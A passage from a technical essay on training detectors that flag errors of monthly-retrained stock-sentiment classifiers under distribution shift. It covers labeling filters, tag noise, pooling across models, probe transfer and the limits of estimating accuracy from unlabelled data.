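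Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared results with and without a filter, but they applied it when testing predictors and with the two models' roles reversed. They tried to predict negative flips when a newer version of an open language model replaces an older one. The filter kept only the questions that the old model had answered correctly, and one of the predictors was low confidence in the new model's answer. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, this predictor's ROC-AUC over five updates was 0.82 to 0.85 with the filter and 0.59 to 0.63 without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the filter lowered the ROC-AUC by only 0.02 to 0.08.

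The large drop is probably due to the questions that both models get wrong. The new model tends to have low confidence on them, so the predictor ranks them near the negative flips, even though they count as non-flips. For someone who wants to catch every error, flagging these questions would be correct. In the invented example, a perfect detector of the earlier model's errors would flag 150 posts, but only 60 of them are positive flips. On the filtered set, every post it flagged would be a positive flip.

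A detector that does well on filtered posts and much worse on unfiltered ones has probably learned from too narrow a set. If there is no filter, developers should read a sample of the posts labelled 1. If many have tags that look wrong or arbitrary, the detector is learning to predict noise. Both models have already classified every post, so it takes little extra work to store the answers for all four cells and apply the filter only at training time, which keeps the discarded posts available for testing.

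### How far ahead to look, and how far back

The window w is the period after a frozen model's training from which its labels come. A classifier that developers update every month is only used on the following month's data, so labels from one month ahead match its use most closely. Those labels alone would give 17 pairs in the StockTwits record, compared with 33 or 48 with the longer windows. Each later month also tends to supply more 1s, because an older model usually makes more errors.

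The extra labels come from models that are more out of date than the one in service. Developers can tabulate the share of 1s by the number of months between the model and the post. If the share rises steeply with that gap, a detector trained on the whole window is likely to flag too many posts for a model that is only a month old. If w is too small, there may be so few 1s that retraining the detector with a different random seed noticeably changes its results.

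A longer window also puts the same post into the training set several times, once for each earlier model. If developers split the detector's data further, for instance to choose its settings, they should keep all copies of a post in the same part. Otherwise, they will test the detector on posts it was trained on.

Developers must also choose how many months the record covers. Guo and colleagues used 18. An old month adds errors to learn from, but they may concern companies that investors no longer discuss or associations that have since reversed. As with the classifier itself, the best amount of past data depends on how severe the shift is. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that developers do not know this in advance. The paper credits earlier work by Mazzetto and Upfal with an optimal solution that fits a model only about log n times for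 n samples, rather than once for every possible length. For a detector, developers could train on the last 6, 12 and 18 months and test each version on the newest labelled month. If the version trained on 18 months does worst, the old errors no longer help predict new ones.

### One model's record or several

A detector trained on one model's record learns that model's weaknesses. But a detector is most needed for the newest model, and there are no later posts yet to test that model on. Guo and colleagues therefore train a single detector on the records of all the monthly models and apply it to each new model as it arrives.

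Pooling records can help even when each model has its own. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, recorded which answers eight language models got right and wrong on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They trained one predictor on all eight records and compared it with eight separate predictors, using the same total amount of training data. The shared predictor was on average 2.22 percentage points more accurate, and its ROC-AUC was 0.041 higher. It also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers were not in its training data, with a ROC-AUC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

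The benefit carried over less well to new kinds of question. On TriviaQA, the shared predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data largely fixed this. A month with an unusual market may need a similar adjustment.

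These results support pooling only indirectly. The predictor of Xiao and colleagues takes the question and answer as text, which has the same form whichever model produced it. The StockTwits detector instead uses each classifier's internal features, and the same feature may have different meanings in models trained from scratch. Continued training probably keeps the features of successive models more alike.

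Giving the predictor the name of the model it is judging also helps. In a version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, which was still better than the 74.5% that separate predictors achieved.

Developers can check whether pooling works for their own models by leaving the newest model with a usable record out of training and testing the detector on it. This matches deployment, where the detector is used on a model newer than those it was trained on. If the detector does much worse on the held-out model than on the others, the older records do not transfer.

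### Right-or-wrong labels or the size of the loss

A correctness label doesn't record how wrong the model was. The alternative is to train the detector to predict a number, such as the probability the earlier model gave to the right class, or that model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) treats this as a regression problem, in which a second model estimates the loss on each input. Part of the expected loss comes from randomness that no model could predict, and the rest comes from shortcomings of the model or its training data. The later-model filter is a crude attempt to isolate the second part.

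Mindermann and colleagues do something similar without discarding any samples. To decide what a network should train on next, they take its current loss on each sample and subtract the loss of a model trained on held-out data. Applied to the earlier and later models, the score is

loss(M_i) − loss(M_j) = log( p_j / p_i ),

where p_i and p_j are the probabilities that the two models give to the right class. Here is how the two kinds of label compare on four invented posts with two possible classes.

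| p_i | p_j | Correctness label | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | discarded | 0.18 |

The first two posts get the same correctness label, although the models barely differ on the first and disagree completely on the second. The third post gets a 0, although the models differ more on it than on the first. The last post has a small difference in loss because both models are badly wrong. Treating it like a post on which nothing has changed is fine for finding out whether newer training would help, but not for catching every error, since the earlier model's answer is wrong.

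Using the earlier model's loss alone is risky when labels are noisy. Mindermann and colleagues randomly switched 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. A network trained on the samples with the highest loss reached only 28% accuracy, because many of those samples had switched labels. Random selection gave 85%, and selecting by the difference in loss gave 91%. Their experiment selected training samples for a classifier rather than making labels for a detector, but in both cases a wrong label produces a high loss that is weak evidence about the model.

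Corbière and colleagues compared two training targets for an error predictor, right-or-wrong labels and the probability the classifier gave to the right class. On the precision–recall measure, the predictor trained on the probability scored 49.9 on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on right-or-wrong labels scored 48.0. On CamVid, where the classifier labels each pixel of a road scene, the scores were 50.5 and 49.0. They suggest that the probability gives the predictor more detailed information, which matters most when there are few errors to learn from.

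The gain is small, and right-or-wrong labels have practical advantages. They need only the classifier's answers, so they work even for a model whose probabilities are unavailable, and their average is an error rate. They are weakest for posts near the decision boundary. To check how much this matters, developers can retrain the earlier model with a different random seed and count how many 1s turn into 0s. If many do, a numerical target is probably better. The probability is a safer target than the raw loss, which has no upper limit. A post with a wrong tag and a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, more than eight times that of a near miss at 0.45, so a few such posts can dominate the detector's training.

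## What the labels assume

A correctness label records whether a frozen model's answer matched a later post's tag. Using these labels to predict errors in a future month requires five assumptions: that the tags are right, that the later model succeeds because it has newer data, that the filtered posts represent those that arrive in service, that features associated with past errors will remain associated with errors, and that the text contains enough information to reveal an error. When an assumption fails, there are usually signs in the record that developers can look for.

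### The tags are right

The tag on every post in the record must match the correct label, or the mismatches must be rare and unrelated to the post's wording. An investor presumably knows whether they expect a price to rise, but their post may not express that expectation.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2020), in *Issues and Perspectives from 10,000 Annotated Financial Social Media Data*, had two experts from a bank's treasury re-read 10,000 StockTwits posts that their writers had tagged. The experts agreed that 2,785 posts were bullish and 258 were bearish. They disagreed on the rest or found no view of the market in them. One post with a bullish tag consisted of Apple's ticker symbol and the word "today".

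When the experts agreed on a post's direction, the writer's tag matched their reading for 97% of bullish posts but only 82% of bearish ones. Among these same posts, the experts judged 28% of those tagged bearish to be bullish, and under 2% of those tagged bullish to be bearish. Classifiers also lose the most performance from month to month on bearish posts, so some of that loss may come from unreliable tags.

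The later-model filter protects well against random tagging mistakes. Suppose the cells in the previous section's invented set of 1,000 later posts show performance against the right labels, and investors then mistag a random 4% of the posts. Without the filter, 34 of the earlier model's 850 right answers would count as errors, about a fifth of all recorded errors. With the filter, only one or two of the 59 posts labelled 1 would be false.

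The filter doesn't protect against wrong tags that follow a pattern. Suppose hundreds of accounts post the same cheerful message about a company and tag it bearish. A model trained on that month learns to answer "bearish", so the posts pass the filter, and the earlier model gets a 1 on each post even though it classified the text correctly.

To check the tags, developers can ask two people who know the market to read a few hundred posts labelled 1 without seeing the tags. If the readers often agree with the frozen model's predictions, the record counts some correct predictions as errors. Developers should count bullish and bearish posts separately, since an average over both would mostly reflect the bullish ones.

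### The later model is right because it is newer

A label of 1 is supposed to mean that the post was learnable and that the earlier model missed it because it lacked newer data. More precisely, it should mean that most models trained on data up to month i would get the post wrong and most models trained on data up to month j would get it right. But the record contains only one model of each kind, and even models from two training runs on identical data disagree on some inputs.

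Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned BERT on standard language tasks, then repeated the training with a different random seed. They report accuracy and negative flips, which together determine the positive flips. The last column below treats the second run as the later model. All figures are percentages.

| Task | First run's error rate | Positive flips | Share of first run's errors that the second run gets right | Share of 1s after filtering |
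|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8.8 | 2.4 | 27 | 2.6 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 14.0 | 4.2 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 9.2 | 2.1 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 16.2 | 3.3 | 20 | 3.9 |

No time passed between the two runs, yet the second corrected between a fifth and a third of the first one's errors. In the StockTwits record, about 6–7% of the filtered labels were 1 for BERT and 3–4% for FinBERT. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and continued training probably keeps successive models more alike than two separate runs are. Even so, chance could explain a large share of the 1s.

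Larger models behave similarly. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On film reviews, average accuracy was 95.7% and two runs were both right on 94.6% of the reviews, so a second run was right on about a quarter of the reviews the first got wrong. This share was about a sixth on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 60% on COPA, a test of cause and effect on which accuracy varied a great deal with the seed.

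*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two training runs disagree, on average, as often as a single run errs, provided that the runs are well calibrated as a group. This means that when 70% of the runs would answer "bullish", 70% of such posts are bullish. With two classes, one run is right in every disagreement, so each run would correct half of the other's errors. The shares in the table are lower than half, which suggests that separate runs of BERT have more mistakes in common than a calibrated group would.

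By the same reasoning, a later model's success is weak evidence that a post is learnable. Suppose that half the writers of posts like the one with Apple's ticker and "today" tag them bullish and half tag them bearish. If each model in effect guesses, the later model is right on half of these posts, and the earlier one is wrong on half of those. A quarter of the posts therefore get a 1, even though there is nothing to learn from them.

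A later model's failure on a post also doesn't show that the post is unlearnable. In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) replaced BERT with a larger or more advanced model trained on the same task data. Around 30–40% of the new model's errors were on inputs the old one had classified correctly. The filter would discard all of these inputs, even though a weaker model got them right.

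Developers can measure the effect of chance by labelling the record with two models from the same period:

1. Train a twin of M_i on the same data up to month i, with a different random seed.
2. Run M_i, its twin and M_j on the same held-out posts from month j.
3. Label M_i's answers once with M_j as the filter and once with the twin as the filter.
4. Compare the share of 1s in the two sets of labels.

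In the invented example, M_j corrects 60 of M_i's 150 errors. If a twin with the same accuracy as M_i corrects 35 of them, 4.1% of the labels in the control set are 1, compared with 6.8% in the original set. Newer data then accounts for roughly 25 of the 60 corrections. If the two shares are about equal, the 1s mostly reflect training noise. A share of 1s that doesn't rise with the number of months between the two models also suggests noise.

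The subtraction gives only the number of posts. To identify the posts, developers can train several copies of each model and label a post 1 only if most copies of the earlier model fail on it and most copies of the later model succeed. This takes several times as much training.

If M_j was trained by continuing from M_i, it has had more training as well as newer data. A fairer twin also starts from M_i and trains for as many further steps as M_j did, but only on posts from months up to i. A simpler check is to compare M_i and M_j on held-out posts from month i. If M_j does better there too, part of its advantage is general improvement.

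Labels of 1 that come from noise can still be useful. The earlier model did make those errors, often on posts it classified with low confidence, and the next model will probably have low confidence on similar posts. But a detector that learns only to flag low-confidence posts adds little to softmax confidence, which is available without training a detector.

### Posts in service resemble the filtered ones

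The later-model filter can't be used once the detector is deployed, because filtering February's posts requires their tags and a model trained on February, and that model doesn't exist while the posts are arriving. The detector therefore has to score every post, including kinds that the filter removed from its training set. In the four-cell example, 90 of the earlier model's 150 errors are on posts that both models get wrong, and the detector's training set contains no errors of that kind.

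The filter would do no harm if, for posts with the same features z,

P(M_i errs | z, M_j is right) = P(M_i errs | z).

The labels assume that, once the features are known, the later model's success gives no further information about whether the earlier model fails. This is unlikely when models share so many of their mistakes. Features that clearly identified the posts both models miss would not solve the problem either, because the filter would have removed nearly every training post with those features, and the detector's predictions for the rest would be guesses.

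Statisticians call a related problem selective labels. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it granted the loan. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a way to evaluate predictions when selective labels and covariate shift occur together, but two of its assumptions, including covariate shift, cannot be tested directly on the observable data. Developers of an error detector are better off than the bank because the posts that the filter discards have tags. If they kept those posts, they can check what the detector does with them.

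If the detector catches 54 of the 60 errors that remain after filtering, its detection rate on those errors is 90%. Its rate on all 150 errors is between 36%, if it catches none of the 90 errors that the filter removes, and 96%, if it catches all of them. Developers can compare the scores of the posts that both models misclassify with the scores of the posts that both classify correctly. If the two groups have similar scores, the detector is missing most of the errors it was built to find, and results on the posts that remain after filtering will not show this.

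### The link between features and errors stays the same

The detector learns from pairs of a past model M_i and a later month j, and developers then apply it to the current model M_t in month t+1. For its scores to remain correct, every combination of features z has to carry the same risk of error:

P(error | features of M_i(x) = z, month j) = P(error | features of M_t(x) = z, month t+1).

This condition allows some features to become more common and others rarer, but it requires that M_t be no more likely to err on posts with the same features. If M_t gets 5% of cheerful Tesla posts wrong during a rally and 40% wrong in a slump, with the same features both times, a detector trained on the rally will not flag the posts from the slump. The condition can also fail if retraining from scratch changes what the features mean.

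In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a learned biological relationship held across cell lines but not over time. They used measured gene activity to predict a fixed score of how strongly each gene product responded in a gene-silencing experiment. A linear model's rank correlation with the score was 0.44 on the cells and day it was trained on. A model trained on a different cell line scored 0.40. The original model scored 0.01 on measurements from five days later. Part of that drop probably comes from how the score is defined, as the difference between the two days' measurements.

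Their diagnostic is still useful. They compared how features related to the target in each setting and found that the relations were fairly stable between cell lines but changed sharply over time. Developers of an error detector can train one version on the first half of the record and another on the second half, then have both score the same posts. If the two rank the posts very differently, the relation between the features and the classifier's errors has changed within the record and may well change again.

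Once tags for a new month are available, developers can check more directly by grouping posts by detector score and computing the actual error rate in each group, month by month. Among posts with a score of about 0.3, the classifier might be wrong 30% of the time in April, 32% in May and 55% in June. The June figure would mean that the link had changed, even if the overall error rate had barely moved because fewer posts fell into that group.

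A steady distribution of detector scores is not a substitute for this check, because the distribution can stay the same however much the meaning of the scores changes. Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, studied monitors that raise an alarm when a stream of scores stops resembling past scores. He constructed a large shift in the data that left the scores' distribution exactly as it was, so the monitor did not detect it. In a later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), he replaced handwritten digits with handwritten letters chosen so that their scores matched those of the digits, and the monitor again could not detect the change. He built both shifts deliberately, and a natural shift would rarely be so hard to detect.

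### Errors are visible in the text

None of this matters if nothing in the text distinguishes an error from a right answer, which can happen under concept shift.

In August 2026, US stocks rose on news that employers had cut 23,000 jobs, because the cuts raised hopes for easier interest-rate policy (Associated Press, *U.S. stocks jump as employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs*, 2026). Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan (2005), in *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News*, found that rising unemployment is on average good news for stocks during expansions and bad news during contractions. Unemployment news carries information about both interest rates and company earnings, and the relative weight of the two changes with the state of the economy.

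Suppose investors keep posting the sentence "Employers cut jobs last month". In an expansion, 90% of them tag it bullish, and in a contraction, 10% do. Developers train a model M during the expansion and then freeze it. M labels the sentence "bullish".

| | Expansion | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a bullish tag | 90% | 10% |
| M's answer | bullish | bullish |
| M's error rate on the sentence | 10% | 90% |
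| Detector's score | s | s |

The score is the same in both columns because the sentence is the same and M has not changed. If the threshold is below s, the detector flags the sentence in both periods, and 90% of its flags in the expansion are false alarms. If the threshold is above s, it misses every error in the contraction. With equal numbers of posts from both periods, training would push s towards 50%, which is wrong for both. More data or computing power would not help, because no function of the text alone can do better at telling the two periods apart.

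Monitoring the stream of posts doesn't help if investors post the sentence equally often in both periods. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that any statistic computed from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do.

Guo and colleagues' detector has information besides the text, because it reads the features of whichever monthly model is in service. A model trained during the contraction represents the sentence differently, and the detector could learn to respond differently. But this information is missing in the first month of a contraction, when the newest model is still one trained during the expansion.

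Developers can recognise this problem by looking for near-identical posts from different months where the same frozen model was right on one and wrong on the other. A few such pairs are just noise. If the model's error rate on a cluster of similar posts varies from month to month more than chance would explain, the missing information lies outside the text. The detector then needs another input, such as the direction of unemployment, a few newly tagged posts or the stock's recent return, which tended to move with the share of bullish posts about Tesla.

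### What unlabelled posts can reveal about accuracy

The job-cuts sentence illustrates a general result. Suppose developers have unlimited labelled posts from the past and unlimited unlabelled posts from the new month. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that these determine a classifier's accuracy in the new month only if they also determine the new P(y | x), the chance of each label for a given input. Without restrictions on how the world may change, they determine neither. For example, the correct labels for the same new posts could all agree with the classifier or all disagree with it. Any method that works without new labels must give the same estimate in both cases, although the accuracy is 100% in one and 0% in the other.

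Restricting the shift makes an estimate possible, but the estimate depends on the restriction chosen. In an invented set of 100 old posts, each contains either "squeeze" or "dilution", and the classifier classifies posts with "squeeze" as "bullish" and posts with "dilution" as "bearish".

| | Bullish | Bearish | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Squeeze" | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| "Dilution" | 24 | 36 | 24 |

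The old error rate is 28%. In the new month, the posts have no tags, and the share containing "squeeze" has fallen from 40% to 20%.

If this is covariate shift, posts with each word keep their old error rate, 10% for "squeeze" and 40% for "dilution". The new overall error rate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. Importance weighting is a common way to calculate this. It weights each old post by the new frequency of its kind divided by the old frequency.

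Under label shift, the mix of bullish and bearish posts changes, but each class keeps its old wording. "Squeeze" occurs in 60% of bullish posts and 10% of bearish ones. For it to appear in 20% of all posts, the bullish share b has to satisfy

0.6b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.2,

so b is 20%. The classifier gets 40% of bullish posts and 10% of bearish ones wrong, which gives an error rate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

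The same unlabelled posts therefore imply that the classifier has become worse or much better, depending on the assumption. The 2022 paper concludes that no single method can work for both kinds of shift. Its proposed method uses old labelled data to pick a threshold on the classifier's confidence, then estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs above that threshold. This method is practical, but it cannot work for both kinds of shift either.

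Assuming that the link between features and errors stays the same is itself a restriction of this sort. It is the covariate shift assumption with "the model errs" in place of the label and the model's features in place of the text. If it holds, and the detector's scores match the actual frequency of errors on unfiltered posts, the average score over a month of untagged posts estimates that month's error rate. If the risk of error at any given features instead changes by at most five percentage points, the estimate is off by at most five points. Any such limit is a guess, because untagged posts cannot show how much the risk has changed.

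Later work has mostly made the boundary more exact. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on estimating performance without labels still relies mainly on strong assumptions about where the change comes from, usually that P(y | x) stays fixed. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) allows inputs and labels to change together, but only in ways that a particular formula can describe. Even within that family, different shifts can produce the same distribution of inputs, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data.

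*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) presents a method that aims for a reliable upper limit on a classifier's error rather than a precise estimate. The method searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new inputs. The limit holds if the correct labels disagree with the first classifier on the new inputs no more than the second classifier does. Checking this condition requires labels for those inputs.

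The alternative is to collect some labels from the new period. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many are needed for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of one. The list has to include the right label often enough for every class. They prove that, when the shift is unrestricted, a rule that meets this requirement under every possible shift without new labels must return needlessly long lists under some of them. The number of new labels needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated inaccuracy in the rule's thresholds, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels.

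Flagging involves the same trade, because a detector without new labels can be safe against every shift only by flagging far more than it needs to in most months. Measuring the error rate takes fewer labels than setting reliable thresholds for every class. If the rate is about 15%, about 540 randomly chosen posts with reliable labels are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points at 95% confidence.

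### When someone chooses the inputs

So far, the posts have changed for reasons unrelated to the detector. But a stock promoter who wants a sentiment index to look bullish, or a spammer trying to get past a filter, has a reason to look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag.

When an adversary chooses the inputs, a low score no longer shows that the classifier is probably right. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of the low-scoring posts that people ordinarily write. An adversary who can find such errors will submit only those, and the error rate among the adversary's low-scoring posts approaches 100%. Developers can't predict this rate from the detector's record, because the adversary picks the inputs after they have trained the detector and can change tactics once they retrain it.

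Guarantees are still possible under different conditions. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, designed a method for test inputs that an adversary with full knowledge of the system may have chosen. The method examines the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any, and declines to answer where another classifier of the same family, equally consistent with the training data, would give a different answer. It guarantees few errors on the inputs it answers and few refusals on inputs from the original distribution.

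The guarantee comes with two restrictions that StockTwits would not meet. First, the correct labels must follow a fixed rule from a family of limited complexity, which excludes concept shift and contradictory tags. Second, the guarantee limits refusals only for ordinary inputs, so an adversary can still make the system refuse many hostile ones and burden whatever handles them.

Signs of an adversary include bursts of near-duplicate posts and errors that cluster just below the detector's threshold. Randomly checking unflagged posts is a better defence than watching for these signs, provided the adversary cannot predict which posts developers will check.

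## Training the detector

In the StockTwits study, the detector is a small neural network that takes a vector from inside the frozen classifier and scores how likely the classifier's answer is to be wrong. Guo and colleagues trained a single detector for all their monthly models. This design depends on the models' internal vectors having roughly the same meaning from month to month. Other inputs to the detector avoid this requirement.

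### The original detector

BERT places a special token in front of every post. After the last layer, the vector at that token (the CLS vector, for "classification") represents the whole post, and the classifier chooses between "bullish" and "bearish" on the basis of it. In the standard-sized BERT, it has 768 numbers. The detector takes the same vector:

f(M, x) = W₂ GELU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

M is the frozen classifier, x is the post and h is the CLS vector that M computes for x. The matrix W₁ and the offsets b₁ turn h into a layer of hidden units, each a weighted sum of the numbers in h. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. W₂ and b₂ combine the hidden units into the output.

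If f is a single number, the logistic function turns it into a probability of error, q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). (Two outputs, one for each label, work equally well.) For a post with correctness label c, the cross-entropy loss is

−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q).

If the detector gives a post a 5% chance of error, its loss is 0.05 if the classifier was right and 3.0 if the classifier was wrong. Training adjusts W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ to lower the average loss. Guo and colleagues used AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, and tried three learning rates and two batch sizes.

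The classifier's parameters stay fixed while the detector trains. If training changed them, the classifier would give different answers and the labels would no longer describe it. Keeping them fixed also lets developers compute each vector once and store it. The StockTwits record has about 1,500 filtered posts for each pair of model and month, which comes to between 50,000 and 72,000 vectors, or roughly 200 megabytes.

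The detector has a hidden layer because the risk of error may not be linear in the vector h. Suppose the classifier's last step is a linear score s = u·h + c₀, positive for "bullish" and negative for "bearish". Most of its errors will have s near zero, where its confidence is low. The risk is then high near zero and low far from zero on either side, which no linear function of h can represent. Two hidden units are enough to represent it, since GELU(s) + GELU(−s) is close to the absolute value of s. The detector can therefore reproduce softmax confidence and use the remaining units for other information in h.

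The gain from a non-linear detector varies. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, predicted which test problems a partly trained language model would solve. Linear models on its internal vectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.58, and a small transformer that took the vectors from every layer reached 0.79. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) used a short list of features describing how probable the input's words are under the model, and found only modest differences between logistic regression and a small network. Logistic regression was sometimes better for the smaller models. A network with 768 hidden units has about 590,000 parameters, over a hundred for every error in the StockTwits record, so logistic regression is worth trying first when errors are few.

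### One detector for every monthly model

The detector uses the same parameters W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ whichever monthly model supplies h. It can therefore be used on a new model that has no record yet, and it trains on between 3,300 and 4,800 errors instead of the 200 or 300 in a single model's record.

A vector is only meaningful relative to the model that produced it. Let Q be a rotation. A classifier with vectors h and output weights u gives a post the score u·h. A classifier with vectors Qh and output weights Qu gives every post the same score, because rotating both leaves their dot product unchanged. But a detector trained on h would give arbitrary scores to Qh.

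Continued training makes such a mismatch less likely, because each month's model starts from the previous month's parameters, including its output layer. Training a new BERT each month carries an intermediate risk. Every model starts from the same pretrained parameters but typically gets a new, random output layer, so the direction that separates bullish from bearish posts may differ between months. Networks trained from random parameters, such as the study's LSTMs, may have nothing in common.

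Experiments with probes (small models trained on another model's internal vectors) support this ordering. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two independently trained models whose vectors have the same length. The swapped probes did no better than chance.

The outcome was very different for models with a common ancestor. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models fine-tuned from each. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' ROC-AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. An error detector may transfer less well, because a classifier's errors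 change when the model changes, while the harmfulness of a request does not.

Continued training does not guarantee that an old detector will keep working either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model through further training on a coding reward. A probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from keeping the old probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after their final stages of training and found that probes changed little at the positions of the text itself. The two versions differed at the positions after the text, from the middle layers onward. BERT forms its answer in the CLS vector, so that vector may be especially prone to such changes, and an average over the vectors of a post's ordinary words might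 be a steadier input for a shared detector.

Developers can test for a mismatch by swapping output layers. If February's output layer classifies January's vectors almost as accurately as January's own does, the direction that matters most for sentiment has stayed in place. The test doesn't measure whether other directions the detector may use have moved.

If the vectors don't match, Bakker and Louizos offer a way to put them in common coordinates. They choose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and describe each input by the angles between its vector and the anchors' vectors:

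angle(x, a) = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

A rotation doesn't change the angles between an input's vector, h, and the vectors of the anchors. In the main version of the method, h joins the vectors from all of a model's layers. A new model only has to process the anchors once, and they need no labels. For monthly models, 300 old posts could serve as anchors, and the detector would then take 300 angles as input instead of 768 numbers.

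To test this on errors, they trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Probes transferred from another model had a ROC-AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for probes trained on the model itself. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with a different architecture, transferred probes scored 0.524, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance, although a probe trained on that model's own vectors reached about 0.785. Transfer should be easier between successive versions of one classifier.

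Pooling also mixes models of different ages. Developers can give the detector an extra input, the gap j − i between the model's month and the post's month, and set it to one month when the detector is in use. The detector can then learn from older models' errors without having to predict the same error rate for the newest model.

### Internal vectors or output probabilities

A simpler detector takes the classifier's output probabilities and a few facts about the post, such as its length, the predicted class and the share of its words absent from the training data. Logistic regression on five or ten such inputs needs few errors to train on, and a probability of 0.9 means much the same in every monthly model.

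Internal vectors contain information that confidence does not. A cheerful post about Tesla and a cheerful post about Kellogg may both get a 95% probability of "bullish". If investors have turned against Tesla, only the Tesla post is risky, and confidence cannot distinguish the two. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where a detector based on confidence alone cannot detect a change in the features that leaves confidence the same. Shin and Kim also found that most feature-based scores add little, because they measure how clearly the features separate the classes, which confidence already reflects. A measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class did help, when computed on the part of the features that other scores neglect. Their combined score matched or improved on the standard in 382 of 385 tests under shift.

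Adding a feature-based score can even hurt error detection. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the images that a ten-class classifier got wrong were, on average, farther from the centre of their predicted class than those it got right. Yet combining this distance with confidence and entropy made error detection worse.

A developer needs to know how much the internal vectors add to a detector that already has the other inputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured this for two language models, using a baseline that combined the question, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. On a task where models had to recall the identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, adding the vectors raised ROC-AUC by less than 0.005. The vectors alone predicted errors well on that task, but for one model the identifier alone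 already gave a ROC-AUC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the vectors added 0.029 for one model and 0.039 for the other, whose baseline included the full response.

The advantage may not hold when the data changes. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models whether programs were correct, then predicted which of the yes-or-no verdicts were right. This task closely resembles flagging a two-class classifier's errors. The best predictor for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used only the part of the internal vector that controls the verdict. They located this part by copying pieces of the vector from one input to another and checking whether the verdict changed. The predictor's ROC-AUC exceeded that of confidence by 0.11 on familiar data and by 0.09 on programs in another programming language. For the other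 model, no method was clearly best, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems.

Campos and colleagues trained the predictor in that study only on correct verdicts, so it needed no recorded errors, which are in short supply. It learned to recognise a clear "yes" or "no" in the vector and treated an unclear one as a warning.

Such a detector would be weakest on errors that the classifier makes confidently, and detectors trained on correctness labels may share the weakness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where a language model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained on correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, and the part of their signal that carried over between mathematics and factual recall followed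 the model's own judgement. Concept shift can produce such confident errors. A detector that takes vectors should therefore have to beat logistic regression on confidence when both are tested on data from a later month, particularly on the classifier's confident answers.

### A language model as the detector

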